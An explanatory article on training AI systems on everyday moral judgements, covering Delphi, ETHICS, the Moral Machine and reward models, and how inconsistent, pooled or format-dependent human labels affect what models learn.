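# Training AI on commonsense moral judgements: inconsistency and unintended effects

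## What it means to train an AI on everyday moral judgements

A commonsense moral judgement is an ordinary person's view of whether an act or choice is right, wrong or acceptable, made without appealing to a moral theory. Examples include the judgements that it is rude to ignore a friend's call and that it is fine to turn down an invitation. Since about 2020, researchers have collected large numbers of these judgements and used them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what words come next. They hope that a system trained on judgements about everyday cases will treat new cases as people would want.

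One clear attraction of training an AI on verdicts about cases is that nobody has to choose a moral theory first. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, argue that society has not agreed on general principles, so scientists who wrote principles into a machine would be imposing their own. Principles are also hard to apply. When someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, the rule against lying conflicts with the rule against hurting people, and neither rule settles which should give way, but a person asked about the case can still give an answer.

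Commonsense moral principles have also long been known to lack consistency and clarity at times, even within one culture at one moment. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, citing Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*. Their paper introduced ETHICS, an early large collection of moral verdicts for testing language models. A model trained on these verdicts learns the inconsistency too.

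### From a question to a model's answer

Jiang and colleagues assembled the Commonsense Norm Bank to train Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on situations described in a few words. Most of the collection comes from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry, for which paid online workers read short situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of simple stories. The workers responded with rules of thumb, each of which has two parts, an action and a judgement on it. For example, if someone let a friend's call ring out because they did not feel like talking, a worker might respond with the action "ignoring a friend's call" and the judgement "it's rude". A further annotation classes the action as positive, negative or discretionary (up to the person). The label for this case is the class "negative" and the words "it's rude".

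The researchers turn the label into a training example by pairing it with a description, so that the input is "ignoring a friend's call" and the target is "negative, it's rude". They then make more examples by recasting the action as a question, varying the grammar, and adding details of the situation. They also write a statement for the model to accept ("it's rude to ignore a friend's call") and an opposite one for it to reject. By their own counts, about 292,000 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry became roughly 1.45 million examples, or about five per rule. The 1.7 million judgements usually cited for the Norm Bank therefore include rewordings, so one hasty answer can enter the training data several times.

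After training, the model produces verdicts on descriptions that nobody has labelled. Delphi's output for ignoring a phone call from a friend is "it's rude". If the description adds that the two have just had a fight, or that the call comes during working hours, the output becomes favourable.

"Rude" is a milder charge than "wrong", and some critics think the collection mixes judgements that do not belong together. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) points out that Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is more a comment on prudence or health than a moral judgement. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, defends the broad scope by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions.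 Even if no such line exists, the class label loses information, because bad manners and cruelty both count as "negative" and only the accompanying words distinguish them.

### Two uses for the same labels

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on chosen examples or rewards. In the simplest case, each example pairs a situation *s* with a verdict *j*, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to increase the sum of log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all the examples. The term *p*(*j* | *s*) is the probability the model assigns to the verdict that the person gave. Talat and colleagues presume that Delphi was trained with this objective or a similar one. Nothing in the formula refers to right and wrong, so the same procedure could also train a model to predict film ratings.

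It is unclear how much human labels teach a model, since the text it has already learned from is full of moral talk. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tests a method that uses no human labels for training. The method searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that contain no logical contradictions, then fine-tunes the model on them. On a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank items, these labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. For three of the four, fine-tuning on them worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. So models have much of the ability to predict everyday verdicts before anyone supplies a label. However, the study still measured success by agreement with the crowd, so if the search had found a more coherent set of verdicts that differed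 from the crowd's for good reason, the differences would have counted as errors.

In the other main use, which is less direct, developers fit a model, called a reward model, to human judgements and then use its scores to train another model. The judgements are usually comparisons. For example, a person reads two replies to a user who wants to dodge a friend's calls and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to give that reply the higher score. The second model then writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more frequent. At this stage, the scores replace the person's judgements.

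ETHICS contains a small version of the first half of this process. Hendrycks and colleagues had workers rank pairs of scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, then trained models to compute a score *U* such that *U*(*s*₁) > *U*(*s*₂) whenever the workers had ranked *s*₁ above *s*₂. Only the order of the scores is meaningful. A reward model therefore needs judgements that can be put in an order, which is not always possible with people's judgements.

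A language model can also do the judging. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model compares pairs of its own moral arguments, and its choices supply the reward for its further training. The study concludes that training can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgement.

Conflicting labels affect the two uses differently. A model fine-tuned to predict verdicts may give inconsistent or wrong answers, but a user can see those answers. With a reward model, the conflict affects the scores used to train a second model, which is never shown the labels. This makes it much harder to trace a bad reply back to the conflicting judgements.

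### Four kinds of conflict

Imagine that Ana labels cases for a company that is building a phone assistant, a program that decides which calls to put through.

Ana can disagree with her own earlier answer. On Monday she labels ignoring a friend's call as rude. Three weeks later she sees the same item again, word for word, and labels it acceptable. At most one of these labels can express her settled view, if she has one.

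Her judgements can also conflict with each other, even if she would repeat every one of them. She rates the wrongness of cases one at a time, from 0 to 10, and gives 6 to ignoring a friend's call and 4 to cancelling dinner with that friend at an hour's notice. But when asked which is worse, she says cancelling dinner. A model fitted to her ratings would learn the opposite order from one fitted to her comparison, and only a test that puts the cases side by side can reveal the conflict.

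A person's moral judgements can also be compatible with one another but lead, when followed consistently, to a result that the person rejects. Each time a friend calls, Ana sincerely judges that ignoring the call would be rude, so the assistant puts every call through. She has forty friends, and by Friday she has finished no work and missed her daughter's bedtime four times. No two of her labels contradict each other, but she judged each call separately, and nobody asked her about the effect of taking them all.

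Finally, people disagree with one another. Ana says that ignoring the call is rude, while her colleague Ben says that it is up to you, and each would give the same answer tomorrow.

The problems discussed here are changed answers, verdicts that do not fit together, and unwelcome results, all of which can arise within a single person's judgements. Disagreement between people is a large, separate topic, but it matters here when developers pool labels, because pooling can put a contradiction into the data that no contributor holds. When Jiang and colleagues extended Delphi's training with 78,131 queries from the public, they had at least three people check each answer and kept the differing answers in the data. Training data that combined Ana's and Ben's answers would contain two answers to one question, even though each person is consistent.

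Many dataset builders deal with this by throwing out contested cases. For the short everyday scenarios in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues had five workers relabel each one and kept it only if at least four agreed. For longer stories from Reddit, they required at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. Filters like these remove much of the disagreement between people, but they do less than they seem to about the other conflicts. If five people answered by tossing coins, at least four of them would still agree 37.5% of the time, though the Reddit threshold is far stricter. Agreement on single cases, however strong, also doesn't show that the verdicts are consistent with each other. A whole town could share Ana's two ratings, her opposite answer when the cases are side by side, and her lost week.

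### Predicting a verdict and deciding what is right

"Most people think it is rude to ignore a friend's call" is a descriptive statement about what people judge, and a survey could prove it false. "It is rude to ignore a friend's call" is prescriptive, or normative, because it is a judgement of the act itself. A training label is worded like the prescriptive statement, but it is evidence for the descriptive one.

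The people who build the datasets describe them differently. Hendrycks and colleagues present their commonsense task as a test of normative knowledge, or knowledge of what should be. Jiang and colleagues copied the short scenarios from that task into the Norm Bank, which they call a descriptive record and released without endorsing the verdicts as correct. The second description is safer because workers supplied the verdicts, and a model scores well by matching them whether or not they are right.

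Talat and colleagues doubt that a model trained on moral judgements can merely describe them. They argue that a model that gives verdicts on new cases is already prescribing, whatever its makers intend. Jiang and colleagues reply that the World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them, and that Delphi's outputs can be read in the same way. That is fair as a account of intention, but Delphi outputs "it's rude" without the percentage and named population that a survey gives. The journal version also reports that Delphi has guided software agents away from harmful acts in a text-based game and has picked sentences for a story generator. In both cases its predictions determine what another system does, and so work as prescriptions. Jiang and colleagues themselves say that treating common opinion as binding would need further arguments, which they do not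 offer.

The average of many people's moral judgements may not be the right one. Talat and colleagues compare the idea that it is with Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the mean guess was very close to the truth. They say that morality, unlike the weight of an ox, has no answer that anyone can check. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether there are moral truths that averaging might approach. Even if there are, averaging works only when people err in different directions, so it does not remove a prejudice that most of them share. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

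The two groups also disagree about what conflicting labels mean for the project. Talat and colleagues argue that a description of moral opinion should contain conflict, but that this conflict makes the same data unfit as a source of prescriptions. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting judgements. They point to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting judgements about cases and general principles until they fit each other. This is a good defence of what philosophers do but a weaker defence of Delphi, which, as Jiang and colleagues concede, does not resolve inconsistencies in the way the method requires. Ordinary fine-tuning has no step at which someone compares two conflicting labels and rejects one.

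Even if the crowd's moral judgements are sound and a model predicts them well, the model can still act badly. One reason is that training on questions about moral judgements shapes the model's answers to such questions, but may not change its actions. An assistant might correctly say that ignoring a friend's call is rude, then block the call because it was told to protect its owner's working hours. Whether the judgement influences the action depends on how developers connect the two.

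High accuracy may also rest on superficial cues. RoBERTa-large, a language model that Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned on their commonsense scenarios, matched the human label 90.4% of the time on the ordinary test. On a version with the easy items filtered out, the figure was 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Both tests left out real dilemmas by design, so these results are little evidence of how the model would do on cases where a wrong act is hardest to spot.

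Even a reward model that ranks 95 in 100 pairs of replies as people would can mislead the model it trains. Training pushes that model towards whatever scores highest, including replies that score highly by mistake, so the pairs it meets are not a fair sample. *Consistency Is Not Validity* guarded against one form of this problem. A model rewarded for arguing well about a dilemma could earn the reward by proposing an easy compromise wherever the dilemma allowed one, so the paper first used a logic solver to verify that the duties in each dilemma could not all be met at once.

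## Choosing how to ask people for moral judgements

Elicitation is the question, answer options and setting that researchers use to obtain a judgement. Ana's employer could ask her whether ignoring a friend's call is wrong, how wrong it is from 0 to 10, or whether it is worse than cancelling dinner. It could also show her what other people think before she answers. Her answers might conflict, and the company's model will learn from whichever one the company collects.

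### A right-or-wrong label on a short text

Many datasets pair a short description with one of two labels. The commonsense part of ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues collected in spring 2020, is an early example. Paid online workers wrote about 10,000 first-person scenarios of one or two sentences, in pairs with nearly the same wording. The narrator does something clearly wrong by everyday standards in only one scenario of each pair. The instructions told writers to avoid giveaway words such as "steal" and "punched", and to imagine whether their relatives would agree with the labels. The first label on each scenario was therefore the writer's prediction of what other people would say, which could differ from the writer's own view.

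The rule that at least four of five other workers must agree on the label removes badly written scenarios as well as controversial ones, but many controversial scenarios can still pass. Suppose that 70% of people think an act is wrong and 30% think it is not. The chance that at least four of five randomly chosen workers agree is about 56%, so the scenario will probably stay in the dataset, and its label won't show that people disagreed.

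The researchers also avoided divisive topics, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, from the start. As a check, they had ten workers in India label each short test scenario. The majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches. But because divisive topics had been excluded, the check did not cover the subjects on which the two groups of labellers were most likely to differ.

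Even a label that everyone agrees on omits a lot of information about the act. The label "wrong", like "negative" in the Norm Bank, covers both bad manners and cruelty, and "not wrong" covers kind acts, neutral acts and acts that are merely not clearly wrong.

ETHICS is now mainly of historical interest. Jiang and colleagues added its short scenarios to the Norm Bank, and later datasets used different formats. For Moral Stories, a 2021 dataset, workers started from a social norm and wrote a situation, an intention, a moral and an immoral action, and the consequences of each. The extra detail raised accuracy from 84% for a model given only the action to 99% for one also given the norm, context and consequences. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) altered facts in the stories, sometimes by changing only three to five words, so that the correct label flipped. Accuracy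 fell from 99.8% to as low as 51%. One person chose the new labels, but such a large drop suggests that the model had not learned which facts the verdicts depended on.

*JETHICS* (2025) is a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS and keeps its two-way label. Another follow-up, *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), reports that academic philosophers relabelled 100 random items from each of the three parts of ETHICS that draw on moral theories, and found many poor questions and labels. They did not relabel the commonsense part, but the items they criticised had also passed a test of agreement between workers, so agreement does not guarantee quality.

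### Votes on real disputes

The other half of the commonsense set, about 11,000 longer scenarios, comes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists the five verdicts commenters choose from: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out facts needed to decide. A dataset with only two labels has to merge some of these, so "the other person was at fault" and "nobody was at fault" both become "not wrong".

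Real disputes posted for a vote are more detailed than invented sentences. In one ETHICS example, labelled "clearly in the wrong", an unemployed engineer leaves home every morning dressed for work, sits in a library all day and tells the family about a job that does not exist. But voters hear only the poster's side and can read earlier comments before they vote, so 100 votes are not independent judgements.

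The way Hendrycks and colleagues counted votes can also exaggerate agreement. For each verdict, they added up the votes on the comments that gave it and treated a negative total as zero. Since totals could be negative, downvotes must have been subtracted from upvotes. For example, comments condemning the poster might get 500 upvotes and 100 downvotes, a total of 400, while comments defending the poster get 100 upvotes and 500 downvotes, a total of −400. The second total is treated as zero, so agreement comes out at 100%, even though a sixth of all the votes favoured the poster.

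Posts whose votes split nearly evenly, between 40% and 60%, went into a separate set of about 1,000 contested cases. In one, the writer accepted a promotion without considering a girlfriend's wish to move away. Models trained on the clear cases could barely recognise the contested ones. Given one of each, they would have picked out the contested post 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither set includes posts with moderate disagreement, such as those where a fifth of the votes dissented.

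Other datasets keep the disagreement. *Scruples* (2020) and *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) both record the distribution of verdicts on each forum story. The later collection covers 22,451 disputes posted between July and December 2024, of which 63% are labelled "not at fault" and 27% "at fault". A model that always sided with the poster would therefore be right on most of these disputes, which is a good reason to compare any accuracy figure on forum data with that of a model that always gives the same answer.

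### Ratings and comparisons

A rating scale records how wrong an act seems, and average ratings can reveal small differences that a two-way label would miss. However, Ana may rate an act 6 and Ben rate it 8 even though they hold the same view, and a scale with few points forces people to give the same rating to cases they could tell apart. Hendrycks and colleagues had workers rank scenarios by pleasantness partly for this reason. Ratings given to cases separately may also fail to predict how people compare them side by side, as happened with Ana's 6 and 4.

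A forced choice asks which of two acts is worse, or which of two outcomes is better. This avoids the problem of what the numbers mean, but it records only an order. One pair from *Scruples* compares asking a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers chose the library request as less ethical, but that isn't evidence that any of them thought it was wrong.

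### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of forced moral choices comes from a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. In each decision, a driverless car's brakes have failed. The user sees one picture of the car staying on course and another of it swerving, with different victims in each, and clicks on the preferable outcome.

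The site varies nine features. Six concern the victims: whether they are human or animal, how many there are, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car must swerve to spare them, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Users see 13 dilemmas per session, two for each of the six victim features and one that is entirely random. The site randomly varies the other three features throughout, within limits that keep the scenes realistic.

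This random variation allows researchers to separate the effect of one feature from the effects of the rest. For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculate an average effect:

effect = (share of groups with the feature that users spare) − (share of groups without it that users spare)

In an invented set of 200 decisions, a car can spare either a young group or an elderly group. Staying on course spares the young in half of the decisions and the elderly in the other half.

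| If the car stays on course | Decisions | Users spare the young | Users spare the elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| it spares the young | 100 | 77 | 23 |
| it spares the elderly | 100 | 71 | 29 |

Users spare the young in 148 of 200 decisions, or 74%, and the elderly in 52, or 26%, so the effect of being young is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. In the same table, users keep the car on course in 77 + 29 = 106 decisions and make it swerve in 94, so the effect of inaction is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06. If the experiment had used only the first row, the estimated effect of youth would have been 0.54, because it would have included some of the users' preference for staying on course.

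The real figures are close to these, at 0.49 for youth and 0.06 for inaction. An effect of 0.49 means that users spared the young about three times in four. It does not show whether everyone did so three times in four or whether three quarters of people always did. The experiment also doesn't show whether people would give the same answer again, because there are about 26 million possible scenarios and hardly anyone saw one twice. Researchers studying who should get a donated kidney, by contrast, have deliberately repeated their questions. The sample is also self-selected, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge.

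### Letting people refuse the choice

The strong preference for sparing the young conflicts with German guidelines from 2017, which rule out distinctions by age and other personal features in unavoidable accidents. This conflict may not be a reason to revise the guidelines. The website gave users no way to say that age should not count, so their choices may not show that they thought it should.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should treat various pairs of groups. About half the participants had to choose which group to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The rest could also choose to treat the two groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% of people saved women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.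 Both sets of participants answered general questions about policy, so the extra option explains the difference better than the change from single accidents to general rules.

In a further study, Bigman and Gray changed the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. When the potential victims differed by sex, 92.6% of people still chose this option, as did 84.7% when they differed by social status. Lawfulness was an exception, since 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

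In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's paper, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options in the main study mentioned killing and the third, equal treatment, did not, which made it more attractive. A car that treats everyone equally could just as accurately be described as one that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people. They also noted that for half of the questions, the more neutral wording in the second study lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points.

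Their other evidence came from the Moral Machine itself. After a session, users could move a slider for each feature to show how much it should matter, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for saving humans, more lives, young people, and lawful pedestrians stayed strong. For sex and fitness, the most common position was equal treatment. It was also the most common position for social status, even though people had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas.

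The sliders have a weakness too, because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference based on their earlier choices, which may have influenced where they left it. If so, the result for social status is more striking, because users moved away from what their own choices implied. A car trained on the choices alone would have favoured executives over homeless people, against the users' stated wishes.

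It is still unclear whether people want age to count. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and the elderly to be treated equally, while most slider users favoured the young. The wording, samples and starting positions all differed, so it is hard to know which result to trust. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people may not yet have settled preferences on these questions, in which case there may be no correct figure for either method to measure.

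Adding an option can also make the answers less informative. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), language models could choose a selfish, generous or balanced option, and every model chose the balanced one every time. The researchers couldn't tell from this how the models would trade one interest against another, so they went back to forced choices, which others have used to run the Moral Machine on language models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a useful compromise, which is to let models answer "equal" or "depends", leave those answers out when ranking their preferences, and report separately how often they occur.

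Some refusals come from people who can think of a better course of action. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes two experiments, with 31 participants in all, that present the same dilemmas with either two or four possible responses. The extra two are a compromise and a response that reframes the problem. In the four-option version, the researchers treat the most popular response as the human preference. This has its own risk, because a response can win with little more than a quarter of the choices.

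### Asking for reasons, or asking after a discussion

People's explanations can show that they reached the same verdict for different reasons, or that someone misread the case. The forum data contain such explanations because commenters usually defend their verdicts. Researchers can also ask about particular reasons. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable to another, then whether each action caused harm or violated trust. If it did, they answered further questions, such as whether it caused a death or restricted someone's freedom. These answers are easier to check than free text, but they can include only the reasons that the researchers thought of.

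Researchers can also decide a moral question in advance through their instructions. The annotators in that study had to treat effects on animals as equal to effects on people. Sparing humans over pets was one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, so the annotators' answers cannot all be what ordinary people would say unprompted.

Whether people give their reasons before or after their verdict also matters. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a study of language models, prompts them to give a verdict on a forum post and then a paragraph of explanation. A model may then use the explanation only to defend the verdict it has already given, and a person could do the same. Asking for reasons first might make people think harder, but it might also favour verdicts that are easy to justify.

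Discussion can also change people's judgements, through either good arguments or social pressure. Ana might start out thinking it is rude to ignore a friend's call, then change her mind because Ben points out that the friend rings six times a day, or because Ben is her manager. Researchers who collect only her final verdict can't tell these cases apart. Recording her view before and after the discussion at least shows that it changed, though not why.

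### Whose act people are judging

The short scenarios in ETHICS describe what "I" did, and the forum posts are also about people. A developer who applies these verdicts to a machine assumes that an act is equally wrong whether a person or a machine does it.

In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption. They wrote a new story in which a supermarket chain's vehicle swerves to avoid another that suddenly changes lane, and the supermarket vehicle goes out of control and kills a pedestrian. Some of the 259 Chinese participants read that a human was driving, and the others that the vehicle was fully automated. They rated blame from 1 to 10. The researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 234 separate chats with each.

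| Who gave the rating | Average blame, human driver | Average blame, automated vehicle | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 3.05 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary. GPT-4's *d* is about five times the human one, which overstates the contrast. Its difference in blame was about twice as large as people's (2.92 points against 1.49), and the rest of the gap in *d* arises because GPT-4's answers varied much less from chat to chat.

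The difference was smaller in an earlier experiment with 325 Chinese participants, which Chu and colleagues reanalysed. When a partly automated car killed a pedestrian, participants' average blame rating was 7.92 if the automated system caused the crash and 7.42 if the human driver did (*d* = 0.27). GPT-4's average ratings were again higher for the automated system (9.01) than for the driver (8.30), but GPT-3.5's showed no reliable difference.

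In both experiments, the question about blaming the machine named "the automated driving system and its manufacturer". People may blame a company more readily than an unlucky driver, so the comparison doesn't show how they judge the machine alone. Another study asked only about the driverless car's responsibility, and GPT-4 held the car less responsible than a human driver in two of four accidents. GPT-4 often explained that developers should share the responsibility. But American participants in the original version of that study had judged the car more responsible than the human driver, so naming the manufacturer can't fully explain why people judged machines more harshly.

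Chu and colleagues call the difference a bias but leave open whether it is justified. It may be reasonable to expect more of a machine that a company has designed and tested than of a tired driver. Either way, a verdict on a person's act is weak evidence of what people would think if a machine did the same thing. Ana's label for ignoring a friend's call may therefore be wrong for an assistant that blocks the call on her behalf. The models in these studies date from 2023, so the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may not hold for current systems.

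A small extra study can often show how much the format has affected the answers:

| Format | Distortion it invites | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong label | Doubtful, neutral and kind acts all become "not wrong", and minority views disappear | Relabel a sample with "it depends" and "not enough information" as options, and keep every answer |
| Forum votes | Early comments sway later voters, who hear only one side | Have new readers judge a sample of posts without seeing the comments or votes |
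| Rating scale | People use the numbers differently | Have the same people compare some of the cases directly |
| Forced choice | A slight or unwanted preference looks like a considered one | Offer equal treatment to a random half of participants, in two different wordings |
| Verdict with reasons or after discussion | People defend a first reaction or follow a persuasive speaker | Record a verdict before the reasons or discussion and another one after |
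| Any format, when the verdict will guide a machine | People may judge a machine's act differently from a person's | Repeat a sample of cases with the machine as the one who acts |

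## Checking whether people give the same answer twice

Ana's label for ignoring a friend's call may be her settled view or just how she felt on Monday. Asking her again would help show which, but most projects that collect moral judgements for AI ask each person each question only once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by asking the same people the same questions repeatedly over two weeks.

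### How to run a retest

Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The first study described each patient by the years of life they would gain, their dependent children, how much they used to drink and their past crimes. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight. Both options were actions, so the answers could not reflect omission bias, a preference for not acting that persists when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped.

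Each session contained 60 choices, and participants could complete up to ten sessions. The same six choices appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers hid these among random pairs of patients, swapped the left and right positions, and shuffled the order of the features, so that people would think through each choice again instead of remembering their last answer. Each session included two attention checks, in which one patient would lose years of life by getting the kidney. The researchers discarded any session in which a participant failed a check.

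Many people drop out of studies like this. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only those who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested, which left 19 and 52. People who keep going through hundreds of kidney choices may be more careful than average. If so, the results overstate how stable most people's answers are.

Response stability is the percentage of times a person gives their most common answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. With two options, stability can't be lower than 50%, and even random answers usually score higher. A person who decided by coin toss in each of ten sessions would score 62% on average.

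| Repeated choice | Share of all answers favouring the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| First study, three easy choices | 99% or more | about 99% |
| First study, hard choice 1 | 92% | 95.3% |
| First study, hard choice 2 | 92% | 93.9% |
| First study, hard choice 3 | 59% | 89.7% |
| Second study, three easy choices | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Second study, hard choice 1 | 63% | 85.8% |
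| Second study, hard choice 2 | 53% | 86.4% |
| Second study, hard choice 3 | 72% | 87.9% |

The figures for the easy choices are less informative than they look. If 99% of all answers favour one patient, average stability has to be at least 99%, because at most 1% of answers can differ from a person's usual one. The hard choices do test stability, because a group can split evenly even if each member always gives the same answer. In the most evenly split case, one patient would gain 10 years of life and had waited longer, while the other would gain 20 years but was obese. Answers divided 53 to 47, yet people gave their own usual answer 86% of the time, so the split came mostly from people disagreeing with each other fairly consistently.

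Stability also varied a lot between people. On the hard choices in the second study, it ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six repeated choices.

### Why answers change

The response times don't support carelessness as an explanation for inconsistent answers. When Boerstler and colleagues left out answers given in under nine seconds, average stability in the second study fell from 93.1% to 92.1%. On the hard choices, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. In the evenly split case, these unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones.

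This suggests that people waver when a choice is close. To measure closeness, the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, using a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and predicts choices from the difference between the scores. People were more consistent when their own weights produced a larger difference between the two patients' scores (a correlation of 0.43 on the hard choices). Part of this correlation may result from how the weights were estimated. The repeated choices made up a fifth of the answers used, so someone who kept switching on a choice would bring the two estimated scores closer together. The number of features on which the patients differed explained little. They differed on all five features in one of the easy choices and in all three hard ones.

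The other 48 or so choices in each session provide a further test. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, made the same prediction about 80% of the time, compared with about 74% for models of two different people. This comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves were fitted to one session each, and having much less data would have made their predictions differ more anyway.

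A better comparison is with simulated participants who always followed a fixed list of rules. Models fitted to separate sessions from the same simulated participant agreed about 88% of the time, so more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could arise even if that person were perfectly consistent. The remaining seven to nine percentage points are evidence of real inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next, but people with fixed priorities who sometimes answered at random would produce a similar gap.

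### The highest accuracy a model can reach

Unstable answers limit how well any model can appear to do. Suppose that Ana gives her usual answer to a hard question 86% of the time. Two of her answers agree if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.740 + 0.020 ≈ 0.76

So if the company asks her twice, it will get the same answer about 76% of the time. A model that repeats one of her earlier answers will match a new one equally often. A model that always gives her usual answer will match a new one only 86% of the time, and training cannot improve on that.

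The calculation assumes that there are two possible answers, that Ana's chance of giving her usual one stays the same, and that each answer is independent of the last. If she remembers her earlier answer and repeats it, her answers will agree more than 76% of the time. The calculation also describes only one person, and a group with the same average stability can have a different rate of agreement. If half the people in a group always give their usual answer and the other half give theirs 72% of the time, average stability is still 86%, but two answers from the same person agree about 80% of the time. The accuracy ceiling for a model that predicts each person's usual answer is still 86%.

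Evaluators should therefore compare a model's accuracy with the ceiling for the questions in its test. If four fifths of the questions have a stability of 99% and the rest have 86%, the ceiling is 96.4%. A model that scores well above the ceiling may have seen the test answers during training.

Asking the same question more than once can improve the labels. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three answers from Ana would match her usual answer 95% of the time, and the majority of five would match it 98% of the time. But if she gives her usual answer only 60% of the time, as she might in a close call, the majority of three would match it only 65% of the time. This is a problem because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, close calls reveal the most about how someone weighs one consideration against another. Some people may also have no preference in these cases, and "equal" would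 then be a more accurate label than either patient. Pooling many people's answers would average out some of the inconsistency, but it would not show what any one of them thinks.

### Noise or a change of mind

People can also change their answers for good reasons. Ana may have decided, after thinking about it, that nobody owes a friend an immediate reply. Her second label would then be better than her first, and a developer who treated the difference as noise would lose that improvement.

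In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tried to tell the two apart. They used six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a bystander can redirect it into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. The 288 participants, mostly British, rated whether the person should act on a scale from 1 to 7, and did so again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise.

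About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% for the surgeon dilemma to 20% for the gas leak. The ratings that crossed moved by an average of 3.6 points, which is more than a small shift around the middle. Forty-six percent of participants did not change sides on any dilemma.

This 14% is the share of cases in which two answers fell on opposite sides, while the 14% in Ana's example is how often she departs from her usual answer. If the same assumptions hold and we ignore neutral ratings, people whose two answers conflict 14% of the time give their usual answer about 92% of the time.

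*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared sacrificial dilemmas, which are unusual, with the general statements in two moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures. Neither kind of question is much like the everyday cases in ETHICS or the Norm Bank, where many answers are obvious and stability is probably higher.

To find out why people had changed sides, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third round. People who had changed sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds were more likely to do so again, with odds about five times as high, whereas the researchers expected changes made for good reasons to last. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking were weak predictors of who would change. The 16% of participants who said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their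 mind accounted for only about a fifth of the changes.

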